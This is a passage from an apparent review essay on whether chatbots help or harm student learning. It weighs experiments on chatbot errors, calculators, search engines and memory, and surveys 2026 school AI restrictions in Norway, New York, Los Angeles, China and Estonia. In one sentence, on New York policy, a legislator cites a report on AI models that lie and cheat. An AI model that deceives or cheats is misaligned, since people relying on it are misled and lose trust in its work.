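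Participants whose chatbot made errors had only about a 15% chance of reporting one, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which does little to protect someone who knows nothing about the subject. Others assumed the chatbot knew better.

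This strongly supports the claim that novices cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. The fall in scores is harder to generalize, because Li and colleagues placed each error in the topic that participants were studying. The result shows how much damage a relevant error does, not how much a chatbot does on average. If a chatbot misexplained one topic in twenty, and each wrong explanation lowered a student's score on problems about that topic by 35 percentage points, the average loss across all topics would be 35 ÷ 20, or less than 2 points. The researchers also did not assign people entirely at random. Because participants could use the chatbot during the practice problems, these scores measure assisted performance rather than mastery.

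In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve maths problems. Three groups received AI-written feedback that was always accurate, wrong half the time or always wrong, and the fourth received none. People learned significantly more than the no-feedback group when the feedback was always accurate, and even when it was always wrong. The researchers suggest that learners noticed the mistakes, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder about the maths.

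The study does not show that errors are harmless. Learners soon notice feedback that is wrong every time, especially in maths, where they can check a calculation, but they have little reason to check the next answer from a chatbot that is right 99 times out of 100. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not clearly learn more than the group without feedback. The test also repeated questions that learners had already seen, so it may not have shown whether they could solve new ones.

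People with more prior knowledge were better at recognising the false feedback in this experiment. In the statistics study, when the chatbot was wrong, scores fell more among those who knew less. These results offer a reason to allow AI only after students have learned the basics, one that research on worked examples could not provide. Tiffany Li suggests that teachers might keep chatbots out of students' first encounter with a concept and allow them later, when students are preparing for a test.

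In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that expressed doubt in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every answer cannot show which ones need checking, and it may put students off the correct ones. Shorter answers helped people notice logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more often.

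### How schools came to accept Wikipedia

Teachers had a similar argument about Wikipedia twenty years ago. Anyone could edit it, its authors were mostly anonymous, and students were already using it.

In December 2005 the journal Nature published a comparison of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. It had sent experts pairs of articles on scientific topics without telling them which encyclopedia each came from. In 42 pairs, the experts counted 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article compared with three. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

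Britannica called the study "fatally flawed" and demanded a retraction. It complained that some experts had seen only extracts, or text that Nature's staff had pieced together from several articles, and that nobody had checked the experts' criticisms. Nature refused, pointing out that the experts did not know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected both equally. This answered the charge of bias well but did not make the counts accurate. Even by those counts, Wikipedia had about a third more errors than Britannica, although newspapers often reported a tie. The comparison also covered only science, and an article on a minor politician might have been much less accurate.

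Schools and universities set their own rules for using Wikipedia without waiting for a better study. In 2007 the history department at Middlebury College barred students from citing Wikipedia, though not from reading it, after several had repeated the same mistake about a seventeenth-century Japanese rebellion. Many teachers settled on a similar rule, that students could start their research on Wikipedia but should not end it there. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew later found that professional fact-checkers used it in much this way, often going straight to an article's references.

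The rule works for Wikipedia because its footnotes lead readers to the next source. It works less well for chatbots because their answers may have no links, or links that do not support the statement, and most users do not follow them anyway. A teacher can partly address this by asking students to cite the original source for every claim, which gives them a reason to open it, though some may cite it without doing so.

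### Teachers and websites make mistakes too

Defenders of chatbots can reply that students have never had an infallible source. Nobody has good figures on how often teachers are wrong, but No More Marking thinks an average teacher might make one error in every thousand statements, close to LearnLM's rate. Textbooks are not always better. In 2001 the physicist John Hubisz and his colleagues compiled about 500 pages of errors from twelve widely used American middle-school science textbooks. A pupil without a chatbot may also ask a classmate or use a search engine, which in NPR's test passed on falsehoods more readily than chatbots did.

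This reply defeats the simplest form of the reliability argument. If novices should learn only from sources they can trust without checking, they should also give up most of their teachers and books. On common school science topics, a current model is probably more reliable than a classmate or a random website, and about as reliable as many textbooks. It is a poorer choice for recent events, local rules, obscure facts and judging a student's own reasoning.

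But even if chatbots made mistakes no more often than other sources, their mistakes would do more harm. When a teacher writes the wrong sign on the board, two or three puzzled pupils usually put up their hands, and the whole class hears the correction. A pupil alone with a chatbot has no classmates to notice the mistake. The Middlebury mistake came to light partly because several students had copied the same sentence from one article, whereas thirty students with chatbots might bring in thirty different mistakes, each of which the teacher would take for an ordinary slip. A pupil can also talk a chatbot out of the right answer, which can't happen with a textbook.

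Schools can restore some of this protection. If pupils compare chatbot answers in class, or developers supply checked solutions in advance, errors become rarer or easier to catch. The reliability argument therefore supports keeping chatbots from being a beginner's only source, but only weakly supports banning them from learning altogether.

### If chatbots were never wrong

A student who copied out a chatbot's solutions would miss the practice even if the chatbot answered every question correctly, cited a genuine source each time and never accepted a student's mistake. The fractions experiments came close to this case, since GPT-5 had every correct answer and people still did worse once they no longer had access to it.

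More accurate chatbots could even leave students with less practice. Students who know that a chatbot makes mistakes have some reason to read its answers carefully, and those who catch a mistake have done part of the mathematics themselves. They would lose that reason if the chatbot were always right.

Good teaching design does not guarantee accuracy. A tutor could make a pupil do every step of the work and then approve 7 × 8 = 54. A school that bans chatbots because of their mistakes will have to reconsider as error rates fall, but better accuracy is no reason to change a ban meant to stop pupils from copying answers.

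## Evidence from calculators and search engines

Pocket calculators, which reached classrooms in the 1970s, and search engines, which followed about 25 years later, also gave students answers they had not worked out. People on both sides of the argument about AI cite them as precedents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared ChatGPT to the calculator, which schools adapted to by changing what they tested. Critics cite experiments in which people remembered less when they expected to be able to look a fact up. Calculators did little harm to pupils' written arithmetic. But in the studies that show this, pupils mostly used calculators in lessons, for one step of a problem, while a student at home can have a chatbot do every step.

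### Calculators in schools since the 1970s

The first objections to calculators resemble today's objections to chatbots. Some teachers feared that children would be unable to "count if their calculator batteries ever go dead", a press remark from the time quoted in *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann et al., 2026). Reformers hoped that calculators would spare pupils tedious sums and leave more time for solving problems.

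In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main American association of maths teachers, recommended that schools take full advantage of calculators at every grade level. Two decades later, critics still wanted to ban calculators from elementary schools. Lee Stiff, the council's president from 2000 to 2002, accused them of presenting the worst classroom practice as standard, and argued for training teachers better instead.

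Until 2013, 11-year-olds in England could use a calculator in one paper of their national maths tests. The government removed calculators from the tests in 2014. Under its new curriculum, teachers were to introduce calculators only near the end of primary school, to pupils already secure in written and mental arithmetic. Because the curriculum and the tests changed at about the same time, later scores cannot show whether removing calculators helped.

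### Written arithmetic after calculator use

The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis that Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published in 1986. It followed Hembree's 1984 doctoral dissertation, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, which combined 529 results from 79 research reports on pupils from kindergarten to Grade 12. In most grades, average pupils who used calculators alongside traditional maths lessons got better at pencil-and-paper work, both in routine exercises and in problem solving. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills.

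This exception is hard to interpret. It could support the practice argument, since pupils of that age are usually learning to multiply and divide larger numbers on paper, and a calculator could replace the practice they need. But younger pupils are learning arithmetic too, and Hembree reported no such harm among them. A reviewer who examines every grade separately is also fairly likely to find one odd result by chance.

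Results also depended on whether pupils could use the calculator in the test. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a 1980 review of 34 studies, had already found that the benefits for computation were greatest when they could. Ellington applied Hembree's method to 53 studies in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), and to 54 in a version published in 2003.

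| Review | Tests with a calculator | Tests without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 review, 34 studies | Better computation; little benefit for concepts | Smaller benefits |
| Hembree and Dessart, 79 reports | Better computation and problem solving | Somewhat better basic skills, but harm in Grade 4 |
| Ellington, 54 studies | Better computation and problem solving | Mixed results, but no harm |

Only the right-hand column concerns mastery. Voinea and colleagues summarise it as minimal gains and no losses. *Calculator Use*, a research brief from the teachers' council, NCTM, draws on nearly 200 studies and also finds no negative effects on skills. That claim is a little too strong, given Hembree's result for Grade 4, and the council had recommended calculators since 1980. But across the studies, most pupils who used calculators in lessons could still do sums without them.

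These reviews kept tests taken with calculators separate from tests taken without them, so they avoided the worst fault of many meta-analyses of ChatGPT, but they share some of the others. In the typical study of the 1970s, one or a few classes used calculators and others did not, so a better teacher could have produced the difference. Dessart also supervised Ellington's dissertation, so the two main meta-analyses are not entirely independent. Ellington called for more research on retention.

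Students in the Turkish high school scored 0.2 SD lower once the plain chatbot was gone. One likely reason calculators did not have this effect is that pupils in the calculator studies kept doing arithmetic by hand. Hembree's favourable result is for calculators used alongside traditional teaching, and the largest gains came from courses that teachers or researchers had designed around the calculator. The Turkish students also had a teacher and a textbook, but the chatbot could take over all of their practice.

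Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) describes a later experiment, by the psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz, that directly tested whether pupils should know the arithmetic before using calculators. Third-graders spent a class period on multiplication problems and either worked out the answers or read them from a calculator. Pupils who knew little multiplication did better on a later test if they had worked out the answers. The more a pupil already knew, the smaller this advantage was. Rittle-Johnson concluded that children should first learn to calculate answers on their own, and that calculators are fine after that, even for basic multiplication facts.

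This looks like the opposite of the expertise reversal effect, in which beginners learn more from being shown how to solve a problem. The difference may be that the pupils saw only answers. For 7 × 8, a calculator displays 56, with no steps for a beginner to study. A chatbot that explains why the answer is 56 gives the pupil something closer to a worked example. The experiment is good evidence against giving beginners bare answers, but weaker evidence against giving them explanations.

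### Cognitive offloading and the Google effect

Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use an external tool or a physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as writing a shopping list or turning a map to match the street. Offloading can be sensible, because someone who has written down a phone number is free to think about other things. It causes trouble in school when students offload the work that the lesson was supposed to teach. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, point out that earlier digital tools mostly took over narrow tasks such as storing information, whereas generative AI can also take over summarising, understanding and reasoning.

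Much of the worry about search engines goes back to four experiments by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google Effects on Memory*.

In the first experiment, people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours that various words were printed in. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colour of computer-related words such as "Google" than of other words. People are slower at this task when a word's meaning distracts them, so the researchers inferred that not knowing an answer makes people think of computers.

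In the second experiment, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased later recalled more of them. Telling some people in each group to remember the statements made no clear difference.

In the third experiment, the computer displayed a message after each statement saying that the statement had been saved, saved in a particular folder or erased. People were slightly better at recognising the statements they thought had been erased.

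In the fourth, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders with generic names such as "Facts" and "Data". People recalled about 23% of the statements but named the right folder for 49%. Sparrow and colleagues took this to mean that people remember where to find information better than the information itself. But the comparison was uneven, because people had to recall the statements without any cue, whereas the question about the folder reminded them of the statement, and a random guess would be right about 17% of the time.

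Nobody in the memory experiments used Google, despite the paper's title. The British Psychological Society pointed out at the time that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. If so, the experiments show something about storing information outside memory in general, but little about the internet.

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from Nature and Science, mostly with much larger samples. Thirteen replicated, but the colour-naming experiment was among the eight that did not. Camerer's team did not repeat the other three Google experiments, so this failure does not change the evidence on saved and erased statements. Schooler and Storm later found that people remember saved information less well only if they have reason to trust the computer to save it. In a 2024 meta-analysis,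 Gong and Yang found an overall Google effect, which was weaker in people who already knew more about a subject. However, they pooled studies with very different measures, so their result gives little indication of how much a student would forget.

The surviving result is relevant to chatbots, because students who expect always to have one may see no need to remember what it tells them. An exam without AI ought to restore that need, but it may not be enough. Telling people to remember made little difference in the second Google experiment, and the Chinese students who used AI for homework all knew that closed-book exams were coming. However, the Google experiments tested memory for isolated facts, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, a few minutes after people had read them. Forgetting a fact like that is different from losing a skill.

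### Feeling knowledgeable after a search

A second line of research examines what people think they know. In nine experiments published in 2015, the psychologist Matthew Fisher, with Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil, asked people to find explanations for questions such as how a zip works. Some searched the internet and others did not, and then everyone rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects, such as the weather or American history. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches had taught them nothing about those subjects.

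Fisher and colleagues then tried to remove the effect, but it persisted when both groups read the same explanations for the same length of time, and when people had no choice in what they searched for. People who had searched also expected their brains to be more active while they answered the later questions. The illusion appeared even after searches that failed to find an answer, so the act of searching seems to matter more than what people find. The researchers concluded that people mistake knowledge they can reach online for knowledge in their own heads.

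*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments in which people who searched for explanations again rated their own ability to explain higher than people who only read the same explanations. The pictures on web pages did not account for the difference. This is stronger evidence than the first Google experiment, but it concerns people's ratings of themselves and does not show that those who searched had learned less.

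If searching creates this illusion, a chatbot might create a stronger one, because it presents the knowledge in a conversation, but the evidence is mixed. The Turkish students with the hint-giving tutor overrated their exam results, while the Middlebury students judged ChatGPT's effect fairly accurately. In the largest comparison of chatbots with search engines, people who had used a chatbot described their knowledge as shallower than those who had used a search engine did.

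### Learning from search results or from a chatbot

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. In a typical one, people learned about a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either ChatGPT or ordinary Google results, then wrote advice on it for someone else. ChatGPT users felt less invested in their advice, wrote less of it, and were less original. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators who did not know where the advice came from rated the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than that of people who had searched.

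To test whether the chatbot had simply supplied fewer or worse facts, the researchers gave both groups identical facts in one experiment, as a summary or as a set of web pages. In another, they compared Google's AI summaries with its ordinary links. The summaries still led to shallower knowledge, according to *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025). Adding links to the chatbot's answers did not help much either. In one such experiment with about 800 people, described in Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, only about one in four clicked on a link.

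These large randomized experiments are good evidence that people engage less with a summary than with pages they have chosen and compared. They are less convincing about learning, because the outcomes were people's own reports and the advice they wrote, and a person may know more about gardening than their written advice shows. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) has the same limitation. In that study, 91 university students used ChatGPT or Google to research the nanoparticles in sunscreen and make a recommendation. The ChatGPT users found the work easier but justified their recommendations less well.

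A preregistered experiment by Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and two colleagues, *Search or Chat?* (2026), found no such difference. They assigned 194 adults to research a familiar controversy, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot. Everyone listed arguments for and against before and after the research. The search group added an average of 2.58 new arguments and the chatbot group 2.77. Graders also scored people's reasoning from 0 to 4, and the averages were almost the same, at 2.85 and 2.82. The chatbot group took longer, spending about eight minutes on the task compared with five and a half for the search group.

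The difference in new arguments is about 0.09 SD in the chatbot's favour, but with 194 people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.4 SD. A large loss is therefore unlikely, but the experiment barely rules out one the size of the Turkish loss. Most people can also think of arguments about school uniforms without any research, so participants had little to learn from the tools.

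In a longer study by Mittal and colleagues, participants spent at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. The Google users had to add a code to each search to turn off its AI summaries. On a final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 points and the Google group 12.9, a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations.

However, only 35 of the 80 people who started were in the final comparison, 14 with ChatGPT and 21 with Google. If the two tools were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 14% of the time. The paper's figure of 7% counts only gaps in Google's favour. Since more people left the ChatGPT group, the two groups may also have differed in patience or interest by the end.

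The participants' diaries are more informative than the scores.

| What diary entries described | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow or personal question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsing without a particular question | 9% | 44% |
| Choosing sources by their credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Checking a fact against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away a finished product, such as a meal plan or shopping list | 47% | 6% |

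One participant asked ChatGPT how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should contain. It replied with a meal plan and offered to write the shopping list. A Google user with a similar question found a dietitian's explanation of the recommended proportions, and so learned a rule for planning other dinners. Before the study, the two groups did about equally well on a test question about reading a nutrition label. Afterwards, 95% of the Google group and 57% of the ChatGPT group got it right. With nine multiple-choice questions to compare, a difference on one of them could be due to chance, but a plausible cause is that ChatGPT users didn't see real labels, which several of them had complained about.

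So far the chatbot replaced the search engine. The results look different when people have both. Yang, Urgo and colleagues, in *Search+Chat* (2025), gave 40 undergraduates up to 40 minutes to learn about diffusion and osmosis. Half had a search engine, and half had the same search engine with a chatbot beside it. The researchers measured learning as a share of what each student still had to learn:

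gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (100% − score before)

The median gain was 0.47 for students with the chatbot and 0.26 for students without it. A gain of 0.47 means a student made up 47% of the points missed on the first test, for example by rising from 50% to 73.5%. A week later, the medians were 0.38 and 0.17. The gap between them was 0.21 both times, although the paper describes the advantage as less pronounced by then. With 20 students in each group, either gap could be due to chance. Students took the later test online in their own time, so nobody could see whether they looked anything up.

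The chatbot group spent about 13 minutes reading web pages and the search group about 21, so the gain, if it is real, did not come from reading more sources. Most of these students already knew some biology, and many used the chatbot to ask specific questions or get simpler explanations.

Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, also found the best results when students combined AI with web search. They randomly assigned 96 vocational students to AI alone, web search alone or both, and told all of them to verify what they found. The students with AI alone were fastest, trusted the tool most and checked least. Those with both tools scored highest on a similar task where they applied what they had found. But students still had the tools during that task, so the scores measure assisted performance.

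| Experiment | How people used the chatbot | Result, compared with search alone |
|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | Instead of search | Sparser, less original advice |
| Stadler and colleagues | Instead of search | Less effort, weaker justifications |
| Bergh and Vassar | Instead of search | −0.77 SD on questions about their programming |
| Mittal and colleagues | Instead of search | About −0.55 SD, possibly by chance |
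| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | Instead of search | No clear difference |
| Yang and colleagues | Together with search | Larger gain, possibly by chance |
| Contractor and Reyes | Together with search | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD a week later |

The pattern suggests that a chatbot is more useful as an addition to sources than as a replacement for them. But it rests on only two experiments that combined a chatbot with sources and tested learning, and both had students study an academic topic, where explanations are most useful. A researcher could settle this by giving similar students the same topic with search, a chatbot or both, and testing them a month later.

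### One assignment with three tools

Suppose a town had 20,000 people in 1990, 25,000 in 2000 and 30,000 in 2010. A 12-year-old has to find these figures, decide whether the town grew faster in the 1990s or the 2000s, and explain the answer. It gained 5,000 people in each decade, but the rates differ:

growth in the 1990s = 5,000 ÷ 20,000 = 25%

growth in the 2000s = 5,000 ÷ 25,000 = 20%

| Step | With a calculator | With a search engine | With a chatbot |
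|---|---|---|---|
| Find the population figures | Student | Tool lists pages; student picks the figures | Chatbot can do it |
| See that growth should be a percentage | Student | Student, unless a page explains it | Chatbot can do it |
| Do the division | Calculator | Student | Chatbot can do it |
| Explain the answer | Student | Student | Chatbot can do it |

The second step is the point of the assignment. A pupil who thinks growth means the number of people added will enter 25,000 − 20,000 and 30,000 − 25,000, get 5,000 both times and report a tie. The calculator will have done both sums correctly, and her teacher can see from the answer what she has misunderstood. If she had pasted the question into a chatbot, she would have handed in 25% and 20% with a clear explanation, and the teacher would not have seen the misunderstanding.

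Voinea and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of inputs, transformation and outputs. A calculator automates only the transformation, so the student still has to set up the problem and interpret the result, whereas a chatbot can do all three. They add that a bare number still needs interpreting, while a chatbot's answer looks finished. They also say that a calculator is right whenever the student enters the right sum, but a chatbot can give a false answer even to a well-worded question. Better models narrow this gap in reliability but widen the difference in how much of the student's work the tool can do.

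The older tools can do somewhat more than this comparison suggests. Some calculators solve equations and draw graphs, and for years students have been able to find answers by searching for a worksheet's title. Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang compared homework with exam results in a Rutgers University course from 2008 to 2017, before ChatGPT was released. The share of students who did better on their homework than on exam questions about the same material rose from 14% to 55%, which the researchers blamed on answers copied from the internet. But a search engine could supply a finished answer only if somebody had already posted one, so a teacher could prevent this by writing a new question, which a chatbot can answer.

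### How much of the precedent carries over

In the calculator research, pupils who used calculators for some of their arithmetic for weeks or months could still do arithmetic on paper. They needed enough practice by hand, which most of them got from ordinary lessons. This suggests that a machine can do part of the work without preventing mastery. By the same reasoning, a student could use a chatbot's explanation for one problem and solve the next five alone.

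The calculator evidence on timing also applies to chatbots, at least as a caution. Hembree's result for Grade 4 and Rittle-Johnson's experiment both suggest that a tool does most harm while pupils are still learning the operation it performs. With calculators the rule is clear, because a teacher can check that a child knows how to multiply before handing one out. Chatbots have no comparable moment, since a 16-year-old who has mastered fractions may be a beginner at essays, chemistry and French. Schools that applied the rule to chatbots would have to do so skill by skill, rather than treating "after the basics" as a particular age.

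The best-supported lesson is that looking only at tests taken with a calculator greatly overestimates how much students learned from using calculators. Some exam boards dealt with this by setting one paper with a calculator and another without, to measure both abilities. The same arrangement would work for AI, and the gap between the two marks would probably be much wider.

The reassuring result about calculators is the finding that applies least well to generative AI, because it comes mainly from classrooms where a teacher decided when students used them. Voinea and colleagues conclude that schools with good teaching benefited most from calculators, while poorer schools risked using them as a shortcut. For a teenager alone with a general-purpose chatbot, the school records from China and the United States are better evidence than anything from the 1970s.

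Altman's argument has another problem. Schools could change what they tested because calculators left the harder part of mathematics to the pupil. Examiners could stop testing long division and instead ask pupils to decide which numbers to divide. Current chatbots can do that too, and can write the explanation, so there is no obvious harder work for schools to test instead. Some educators propose testing how well students judge a chatbot's answers, but the students who do that well mostly know the subject already.

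## School bans, age limits and national AI programmes

Teachers could judge when a class was ready for calculators, but school districts and national governments are now making that decision for generative AI. The two largest American districts banned ChatGPT soon after its release, softened their rules within months and imposed wider restrictions in 2026. Estonia, by contrast, gives chatbots to its older students.

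### The first bans and their reversal

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, saying it was protecting academic honesty. New York City, the largest, blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). New York officials cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the answers, although News From The States attributes their ban to fears about cheating. The officials' stated reasons are close to the practice and reliability arguments.

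By May 2023 New York City's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT. He argued that fear had made the city overlook AI's potential, and that students would need to understand it at work. That August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said his district was considering a more permissive policy. Hardly any controlled experiments on ChatGPT and learning existed then, so the districts had little evidence for either imposing or lifting the bans.

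Los Angeles later launched its own chatbot and then shut it down, according to Tech Policy Press' *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle with Classroom AI Policy*. Until this school year, its students could use approved AI tools if they were at least 13, had completed lessons in digital citizenship and had read the district's rules on responsible use, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive.

In March 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) released draft guidance that sorted uses of AI by risk into traffic-light categories. It put almost all student use in yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents protested, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

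### Norway, New York and Los Angeles in 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced national restrictions on generative AI in schools in June 2026, to take effect when the school year starts in late August. According to South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026), pupils aged 6 to 13 should not use generative AI "as a general rule", and those aged 14 to 16 may use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision. Developments Today's *Norway tightens school rules on generative AI* reports that schools will teach older students how to use it appropriately.

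New York City announced its restrictions on 2 September (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*). For the 2026–27 school year, children from the city's programme for two-year-olds through eighth grade (ages 13 to 14) may not use generative AI themselves. The rule affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's pupils. The city will also switch off the AI features of roughly 38 other products, or drop a product if it cannot separate them, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026). Companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, are banned in every grade.

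High school students must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and what its risks are. Up to 50,000 of them, or about one in six, may also use one of five approved tools under a trained teacher's supervision. Students will spend 15 minutes a week on Quill, which gives practice in close reading and using evidence, and 20 minutes on Edia, a maths coach. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* specifies that Edia is for practice in class and "never homework". Students on career courses may use the AI tools those courses require.

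Los Angeles announced its moratorium later the same day, to the school board's surprise. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators imposed it on their own authority, in the spirit of a June board vote to limit screen time. That vote set up a committee on AI but did not restrict students' use of AI, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). The moratorium covers every grade for the 2026–27 school year, but only on district-owned devices. The committee is due to recommend a longer-term policy by the end of the year.

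Teachers in both cities may still use AI, though New York forbids them to use it for grading or for decisions about a pupil's promotion or placement. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* highlights this difference between the rules for pupils and teachers. The difference is easy to defend on the practice argument, because a teacher who plans a lesson with AI has already mastered the material. But teachers' use of AI can still affect pupils, as it did in the Turkish private schools where exam results fell in some classes after teachers got an AI assistant.

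New York officials describe the year as time to study AI's impact, and a coalition of parents, students, teachers and experts will report in April 2027. Officials will learn little about AI's effect on learning from the moratorium itself, because every elementary and middle school stopped using AI at once, leaving no similar pupils in the city for comparison, and new limits on screen time began at the same time. The high school pilots could be more informative if the city chose classes at random, but they involve only 15 or 20 minutes a week. In Tennessee, daily sessions of Khan Academy with an AI tutor raised scores by only 0.06 SD in a year. To detect a gain that small, the city would need more than 4,000 students in each group, and considerably more if it assigned whole classes rather than individual students.

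### Learning, privacy and mental health

Støre's main reason was learning. He told reporters that AI makes young children more likely to skip important steps, and that the most important thing in school is to learn to read, write and do mathematics. Norway's education minister had given a similar reason in a letter published by Stortinget, the national parliament. The minister wrote that schools should be very cautious about language models because young pupils are still developing concentration, critical thinking and ideas of their own.

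New York officials gave several reasons. Mamdani made the practice argument, saying that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". The city's policy page warns that generative AI can be inaccurate or biased and can help students skip thinking they need to do. At his press conference, Mamdani also promised that technology companies would not mine children's data. Los Angeles officials said they were reviewing how students use AI in lessons and what safeguards students need.

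Research on learning cannot settle questions about privacy. If an AI tutor doubled what pupils learned, parents could still object to a company keeping their children's conversations. Running the tutor on a school's own computers would mostly remove that objection, but pupils could still copy its answers.

Concerns about mental health support different age limits than the practice argument does. The practice argument is usually strongest for beginners, so most people who accept it would restrict AI for younger children first. Martina Meijer, who teaches fourth grade in New York, told Mills Rodrigo that the city should restrict high school students too, because teenagers are vulnerable and even adults use chatbots as free therapy. New York's ban on companion chatbots addresses part of her concern, whether or not AI harms learning, but students can also confide in general-purpose chatbots.

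The officials cited little research on chatbots. Støre pointed to a decline in Norwegian pupils' results that began in about 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and also blamed smartphones and screens. The decline is a good reason to protect basic skills, but it is not evidence of how AI affects them. The New York mayor's announcement cites no study of learning. Assemblymember Jo Anne Simon, a supporter quoted in it, mentions a report on AI models that lie and cheat, which is about the models' behaviour, not pupils' progress. The city's policy page recommends that families read a Brookings Institution report and a statement by the American Academy of Pediatrics. In *From Risk to Readiness*, Krueger, who heads an association for school technology staff, describes the Brookings report as a "premortem", an exercise in imagining how something could go wrong in order to prevent it. Krueger draws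 the opposite conclusion from the report and opposes bans.

The lack of citations does not make the policies wrong. Almost no trials of AI have involved young children, so a one-year pause can be a reasonable precaution. But policymakers can justify that precaution without claiming that AI has already been shown to harm young children, and the evidence for that claim comes mostly from teenagers and adults.

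### Estonia, China and the American states

Estonia's AI Leap, a partnership between the government and private companies, began in September 2025. It aimed to give about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, and 3,000 teachers, access to AI and training in how to use it. Vocational schools were to join in the second year. The organisers present AI Leap as a successor to Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the late 1990s. They argue that students already use chatbots on their own, so schools should teach them to use AI in ways that support thinking.

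On this reasoning, the main finding of the school records, that many students use AI without supervision, is a reason for schools to get involved. But official access could make copying easier and more acceptable. Researchers at the University of Tartu are studying the students' learning. To show a benefit, they would need to test students without AI and compare them with similar students who don't have access, but a national programme leaves few of those. Final-year students were outside the programme in its first year, but they were older and about to take their leaving exams.

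China's Ministry of Education issued guidelines in May 2025 that set different rules by age. Primary school pupils may not use open-ended generative AI on their own, but teachers may use it with them in class. Lower secondary students may explore it and examine the reasoning in its output, and upper secondary students may use it more widely for inquiry. The guidelines also forbid students to hand in AI output as their own homework. The survey for the largest study of Chinese students took place only a month later, too soon to test whether the guidelines work. Most students in the county it covered were already using chatbots, so the rules would have to change a great deal of behaviour at home.

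American state laws mostly leave the decision to school districts.

| State | What the law does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Every district must have a policy on AI use | In force since summer 2026 |
| Idaho | Districts must write AI policies; the state must set standards for AI literacy; AI may not replace a human teacher | Signed in March 2026 |
| Utah | Schools may not use AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about learning; limits on screen time | Passed in 2026 |

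Klein reports that more than a dozen states considered laws on school devices and digital tools this year, and seven passed them. In New York, Assemblymember Robert Carroll has introduced a bill similar to the city's moratorium. The divisions do not follow party lines. Utah's Republican legislature restricted screens in the same year that the state education board agreed to offer Google's Gemini chatbot to every school, according to Google's *Utah State brings Gemini for Education to all K-12 schools*. A state can do both by limiting screen time and providing AI for the time that remains.

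Requiring a policy does not ensure a good one. Maryland State Senator Katie Fry Hester told Kiowa County Press, in *As AI use in schools grows*, that district policies are "all over the map" and that the worst districts give teachers hardly any guidance.

| Policy | Younger pupils | Older pupils | Closest version of the case against AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Generally none until 13 | Supervised at 14 to 16, then taught | Allow AI after the basics |
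| New York City | None through eighth grade | Brief, supervised use of selected tools | Allow AI after the basics, and then only tools that leave the thinking to students |
| Los Angeles | None on district devices | None on district devices | No AI at any stage, for one year |
| China | No open-ended use alone in primary school | Wider use in secondary school | Allow AI after the basics |
| Estonia | Outside the programme | Access with training | At most, avoid AI that only gives answers |

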